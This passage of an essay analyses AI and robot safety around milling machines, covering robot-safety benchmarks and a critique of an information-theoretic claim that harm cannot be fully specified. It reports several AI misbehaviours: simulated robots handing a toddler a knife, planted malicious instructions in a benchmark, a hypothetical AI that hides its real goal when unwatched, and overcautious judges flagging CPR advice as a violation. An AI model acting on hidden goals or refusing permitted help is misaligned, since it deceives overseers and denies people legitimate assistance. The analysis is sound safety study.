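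Gemini Robotics ER 2 finds the moment in a video when something happens, such as a cup becoming full, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. Hansen and Xu say it runs four times as fast as much larger models and describe this as "the sub-second latency actually required to safely operate physical robotics".

An error of 0.96 seconds may mean the model is early rather than late, and an early stop only wastes time. The table shows how far a machine moves if a stop is late by either Gemini model's average error, or by the delay of the slowest signal from Huang and colleagues' boards. Braking would add to all of these distances.

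| Motion | 58 milliseconds | 0.75 seconds | 0.96 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axis at 2 m/min | 2 mm | 25 mm | 32 mm |
| Axis at 5 m/min | 5 mm | 63 mm | 80 mm |
| Axis at 30 m/min | 29 mm | 375 mm | 480 mm |
| Robot arm at 1 m/s | 58 mm | 750 mm | 960 mm |

Even at the slowest of these speeds, an axis could crush a finger before a late verdict arrived. More time to reason may improve a model's answers, as Jindal and colleagues found, but it also delays them. They also found that smaller and faster models generally scored lower, with GPT-5 mini 20 percentage points behind GPT-5 at naming the likely injury.

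A short delay hardly matters before a movement starts. A model could spend several seconds inspecting the mill before a two-minute program and warn that a wrench is lying on the table or that the clamp seems loose. If the model can only delay the start, and the fixed predicates still apply during the cut, its mistakes can't make the machine less safe than it was without the model, unless operators come to rely on it and stop checking themselves.

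### Good answers and bad movements

A model can give the right answer in conversation and still move a robot dangerously. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested the five newest publicly available Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well when the researchers described the situations in text, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. Alt and colleagues had used the same case as an example of harm without a collision.

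Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the situations to bring out failures, so they warn that these rates don't apply to the real world. The comparison between text and robot still casts doubt on text-only tests like ASIMOV-Injury.

Experiments on real robot arms gave mixed results. In September 2026, the RoboHarm test gave five deliberately dangerous tasks to GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and the robotics model MolmoAct2. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials, 20 of them by one model on one task. A month later, *Inspect Robots* (2026) repeated four of the tasks with six language models. Four of the models, including Astra and Fable 5.1, refused in most trials to mutilate a human-shaped object.

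Refusals are also a narrow measure of safety, because most accidents on a mill begin with a reasonable request, such as moving the table 80 millimetres to the left. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests of rule-following and yes-or-no judgements don't show whether a model understands the hazards around it and makes safe decisions. Its test has 1,092 tasks based on a single moment and 540 that follow a longer sequence of events.

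Yes-or-no scores have the same drawback when the robot touches something. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) points out that, with a limit of 200 newtons, a contact of 201 newtons and an impact of 500 both count as one violation, so it measures how severe each violation is. In one of its experiments, further training with safety labels raised a robot model's share of safe runs from 85.0 to 90.8 percent.

Checks outside the model seem to help more. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon on 92 simulated tasks and 13 tasks with a physical robot. The tasks included dangerous requests, hazards that appeared during the work, and malicious instructions planted for the robot to find. It then added three gates that apply a common safety policy to the model's plans. With the gates, four of the systems scored 0 percent in the physical robot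 tasks, on a measure where lower is safer. Thirteen tasks are too few to show that failures are rare, but the gates improved the scores without changes to the models.

### What the developers promise

Google DeepMind doesn't offer its models as a replacement for conventional protection. Parada describes a layered approach that combines traditional physical safety measures with AI safety. Sermanet and colleagues say that their constitutions are for research only, that people should review any constitution before using it, and that nobody should rely on one where a robot needs safety guarantees. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes the feature that stops a robot when a person enters its area as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

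The terms of use in Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) are stricter still. They forbid customers to use the company's robotics models for safety-critical work, including any area where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. Read literally, that covers most jobs next to a milling machine. Yet factories are an obvious market for these models. According to EconoTimes, Google reported a 96 percent success rate when Gemini Robotics 2.5 picked and packed parts in a pilot at Mercedes-Benz.

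The two are compatible only if something other than the model protects the worker. A good ASIMOV score doesn't establish that workers in a particular factory are protected. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots after installation, calls ASIMOV-Agentic necessary but insufficient, because the benchmark tests a model's behaviour but doesn't certify the whole system or determine what a particular robot may do at a particular site. A company that lets Gemini direct the robot loading its mill would still have to install the distance monitoring or force limits, measure the stopping distance, and decide who may switch the machine back on.

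## An argument that no definition of harm can be complete

Every definition of harm covered so far either misses some injuries or forbids some harmless work. Young (2025) argues in *What is Harm? Baby Don't Hurt Me!* that better engineering can't fix this, because no specification of harm can be complete. Young bases the argument on information theory, which measures how much one thing reveals about another.

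The proof only works with an extra assumption, which is true of some machines and false of others.

### How much a rule reveals about harm

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. If an outcome O can take several values, each with its own probability p, its entropy is:

H(O) = −Σ p log₂ p

Mutual information, I(O;S), is how much knowing S reduces this uncertainty. In Young's argument, O is whether a situation is really harmful. S can be read as how a specification classifies that situation.

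Suppose a mill's door is open. Half the time, a hand is in the gap between the table and the clamp. The table closes the gap half the time, independently of the hand. A panel of doctors has judged the four possible situations, and an engineer is considering two rules.

| Hand in the gap | Table moving | Doctors: harmful? | Rule A: "the table is moving" | Rule B: "a hand is in the gap and the table is moving" |
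|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | No | No |
| No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

One situation in four is harmful, which gives an entropy of 0.81 bits. There is never harm when rule A's verdict is "no", but when the verdict is "yes", the chance of harm is 50%, because the hand may or may not be there. On average, 0.5 bits of uncertainty remain, so rule A provides 0.31 bits of information about harm.

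### From "outside the specification" to "impossible"

Young's theorem states that H(O) is always greater than I(O;S), so a specification always carries less information about harm than it would need to classify every case. The argument has four steps:

1. What counts as harm is settled outside the specification.
2. To classify every case, the specification would have to remove all uncertainty about harm, so I(O;S) would have to equal H(O).
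3. Because harm is settled outside the specification, the specification can't determine it.
4. Some uncertainty therefore always remains, and I(O;S) is smaller than H(O).

Young also goes through four levels of specification, each more sophisticated than the last, and argues that every level leaves a gap.

Step 3 doesn't follow from step 1. Although the doctors decide what is harmful, rule B matches their verdicts in every row, so it provides all 0.81 bits. Information theory guarantees only that I(O;S) can't exceed H(O). The two are equal whenever the specification's verdict is enough to tell whether something is harmful.

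The theorem also fails when the door is closed and nobody is inside. A crushed hand is then impossible, so its entropy is 0. Mutual information can't be negative, so every specification provides at least the 0 bits required.

Step 3 needs a further premise that rules out complete specifications like rule B. That premise can be that the controller lacks necessary data. If it has no sensor for hands, it cannot distinguish the second row from the fourth, and no rule it can compute provides more than 0.31 bits. This impossibility is real, but it lasts only until someone installs a sensor that reliably detects hands.

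Limits on storage could also support the premise. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) lists a "Can't Store It" barrier among its five "pillars of impossibility". A table of verdicts for every combination of 30 yes-or-no facts has about a billion rows and takes up 134 megabytes, which fits on a phone. With 100 facts, the table would have more than 10³⁰ rows, too many to store. But a specification needs a full table only if the verdicts follow no pattern. A rule such as "faster than 2 metres a minute" classifies infinitely many speeds without a table.

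Completeness in Young's sense is also a poor measure of safety. A rule that reversed every doctor's verdict would still provide 0.81 bits of information, because anyone who knew about the reversal could recover the verdicts. A machine following that rule would move the table only when a hand was in the gap. Rule A provides less than half as much information, but a machine following it would never crush a hand, because the table would never move with the door open.

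### Later versions and related results

The second version of Young's paper, which appeared at a conference in December 2025, has a new title, *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion*, and no longer contains the theorem. Young now uses mutual information to distinguish an AI system that has misunderstood its goal from one that hides its real goal. One imaginary gardener openly plants tulips in hexagons because it has the wrong idea of beauty. Another understands what the owner wants but replaces the flowers with grass whenever nobody is watching. Even a complete definition of harm would not be enough to correct the second kind of system. Young acknowledges that measuring mutual information in real AI systems is still very difficult.

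There seem to be no published replies to the original theorem. Other impossibility results are more precise about their assumptions.

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) proves that even if people could write perfectly reliable rules against harm, no algorithm could apply them to every possible program. If someone adds a final step that injures a person to a program that is otherwise harmless, the new program causes harm only if the original one finishes. A universal harm checker could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

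The proof concerns arbitrary programs, and Alfonseca and colleagues note that engineers can verify restricted kinds of program, such as those used in train scheduling. A G-code program without loops ends after its last line, so a computer can check its moves one by one.

In *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification* (2025), Young asks whether an AI system can check that it has interpreted its rules consistently. Young gives each ambiguous term exactly two possible meanings and forbids some combinations. For example, "helpful" can mean doing what users request or serving their best interests, and "honest" can mean not lying or actively correcting misconceptions. Adding "privacy" as a third term gives eight combinations, five of which satisfy Young's constraints.

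Young proves that this problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. With 100 terms, there are about 10³⁰ combinations. The problem is still solvable in principle, unlike the one in the harm theorem. A consistent reading can also be wrong, because the five consistent readings can't all be what whoever wrote the rules meant.

*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI that advises both a defender and an attacker. It uses games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, because harm is easy to define there. If both sides receive the same advice and the attacker can compute at least as much as the defender, then an AI whose advice always lets the defender find the best strategy must always let the attacker do so too.

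A factory could face the same problem, since a safety inspector and a worker in a hurry may both ask an AI how people defeat door switches. But any two of the three conditions are compatible, at least if the attacker needs help. If the AI can identify the inspector, for example through a secure login, it can answer only the inspector. Young's theorem has no comparable exception, since it is supposed to apply to every specification.

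That breadth also makes the theorem less useful. *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2020) criticises theories of AI alignment that classify all technology as unsafe, and calls a theory without boundaries vacuous. If every specification is incomplete, the theorem can't be used to decide which of two machines in a factory needs more protection.

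### Disagreement and change

A weaker claim still holds, which is that people disagree about what is harmful, and that both their views and the conditions around a machine change after the rules are written. The same day's noise was 72 percent of the allowed dose under US law and 428 percent under NIOSH's recommendation. ISO's 1999 definition of harm included damage to property, but the definition in ISO 12100 doesn't.

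If two doctors disagree about a row in the table, there is no single O to compare a specification with, and nobody can calculate the entropy until someone decides whose verdict counts. Disagreement is also a problem for Young's theorem, which assumes that every case has a true answer.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, distinguishes three problems: deciding what an AI system should aim for, finding out what people want, and keeping up when what they want changes. The AI itself can cause that change. Workers who have spent a year beside a fast robot may stop minding how close it comes, and would then answer a survey about acceptable distances differently than they would have before it arrived. Großmann still accepts that narrow, well-specified objectives are achievable under restricted conditions.

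Philosophers disagree about harm too, mostly in cases that are rare on a shop floor. Gardner, in *What is Harming?*, treats breaking someone's knees with a baseball bat as a clear example of harm, and asks whether people can harm others through speech, or harm the dead and the unborn. Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, contrasts theories that define harm as being worse off with theories that define it as being badly off. An operator with a crushed hand is worse off than before the accident, worse off than without it, and badly off, so the main theories agree that the operator was harmed.

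When a machine's table reverses and frees an operator's trapped hand but bruises it, whether the reversal counts as harm depends on the comparison used. The operator is better off than a moment earlier, but worse off than if the accident had never happened.

People can also agree well when the cases are clear. *SEAM* (2026) tests AI agents that use computers on tasks in which every page looks harmless and the harm comes only from combining them. Similarly, a hand in a gap and a moving table can each be harmless alone but cause injury together. Two annotators judged a sample based on 36 rules without knowing the intended answers. They declined to carry out the harmful versions as requested in all 144 judgements and completed the harmless version in 71 of 72. Because the result comes from only two people and deliberately constructed tasks, it provides little evidence about borderline cases,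 but it is evidence against the idea that people disagree about harm in general.

The wording of a rule can fail even when everyone agrees on its purpose. *SpecEval* (2025) describes an OpenAI rule that models should try to prevent imminent harm but avoid advice that could cause immediate physical harm if it is improper. AI judges marked models as breaking this rule for explaining how to perform CPR, which can save a life. Someone who reads the judges' explanations can spot the mistake and reword the rule, but this fixes only one case, and other badly worded rules still have to be found.

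Companies have long had to write contracts that cannot cover every situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that it is routinely impossible to specify an AI system's rewards perfectly, and that designers should plan for the gap. The case for this advice does not depend on an impossibility theorem. One option from contract theory is to renegotiate an incomplete contract when new information arrives. A factory could likewise approve an AI to cut only aluminium, and do a new risk assessment before letting it cut titanium.

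### Is a milling machine like a bridge?

Young contrasts harm with structural engineering, where the gap between specification and reality is small and measurable. If an engineer calculates that a loaded beam will sag by 10 millimetres and it sags by 11, the error is 1 millimetre, and a safety margin can cover it. Young concedes that physical harms may be easier to specify than other kinds.

The danger of being crushed or cut by an enclosed mill is about as measurable as the strength of a bridge. Engineers can test the guard and the brake, and measure how far the table travels before it stops. The closed door keeps hands away from the tool, so the rules don't have to describe every position a hand could be in. These measurements still miss some harms, including those from coolant mist and badly made parts.

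When the door opens, harm also depends on the hand, which an ordinary controller does not measure. A loading robot adds more unknowns. In the earlier example, a robot could touch a free hand at up to 1.35 metres a second, but only at 0.13 if the hand was against something hard. Suppose the robot touches a hand at half a metre a second, and half the time there is a toolbox behind the hand. Whether the contact exceeds the limit then has an entropy of 1 bit, and knowing the robot's speed does not reduce it. A camera that detects the toolbox could remove most of that uncertainty, so even here the gap comes from missing data.

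New tasks are harder, because the designers may not know which data will matter. They also can't rely on a robot to notice that a task doesn't make sense. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) tested two versions of GR00T, a model that turns images and instructions into robot movements. Neither version held still in any of 400 trials with impossible instructions. One version completed some other task available in the scene in 61 percent of the trials, and the other did so in 73 percent. The danger in these trials came from the robots having no way to refuse, not from a vague definition of harm.

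*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends assessing the whole system, including its tools and permissions, because restrictions can remove some consequences of a failure whatever the model does. In a machining cell, that could mean letting an AI choose among 20 tested robot movements but not invent new ones. The specification would then have to cover only those movements and the places where people might stand, which is a far smaller task than specifying harm in general.

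### The cost of caution

Young recommends building systems that act cautiously when they are uncertain and that degrade gracefully, losing abilities step by step instead of failing all at once. This is good advice even if the theorem is wrong, because real controllers lack data, but Young doesn't discuss the drawbacks of caution.

To be cautious, a system first needs an estimate of its own uncertainty. *CATWAY* (2026), a method for robot decisions, uses a language model to estimate how likely an instruction is to be clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe. Another of its prompts has the model judge whether an instruction would break a safety rule or comes from someone without authorisation. Such an estimate depends on the existing rules, so it could give high confidence to a wrong answer when no rule mentions the hazard.

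*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) argues that a system should count uncertainty towards its estimate of harm instead of hiding it behind a benign explanation. If a camera can't tell whether the object on the table is an empty glove or a hand, the controller should include the possibility of a hand in its estimate.

This principle leads to more stops. If an AI needlessly stops a hand-loaded mill at 1 percent of its 57,600 yearly door openings and each stop takes two minutes to clear, the factory loses about 19 hours of production a year, which is much less serious than a lost finger.

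The larger difficulty is that stopping can also injure someone, for example when a vertical axis sinks after losing power. Suppose an AI cuts the power whenever it estimates at least a one-in-a-million chance of an injury, and one power cut in 100,000 drops the spindle head onto somebody. When the chance of injury is right at that threshold, the AI would cause ten injuries for every one it prevented. A cautious system must therefore estimate the danger of stopping as well as the danger of continuing.

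Graceful degradation helps because it adds options between full speed and no power. Slowing an axis from 5 to 2 metres a minute, for example, more than halves the distance it travels before an operator can stop it. The controller could also hold the axis still with the motor on and call an operator.

In the second version of the paper, Young suggests that overly cautious language models may be a failure of alignment, because training may have shifted their goal towards avoiding risk above all else. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) makes a related point about filters for AI output. Its theorem takes the list of forbidden outputs as given, so perfect compliance doesn't show that the list is right or that nothing on it was needed. On a milling machine, a rule against reversing the table while a hand is near it would also forbid the movement that frees a trapped hand.
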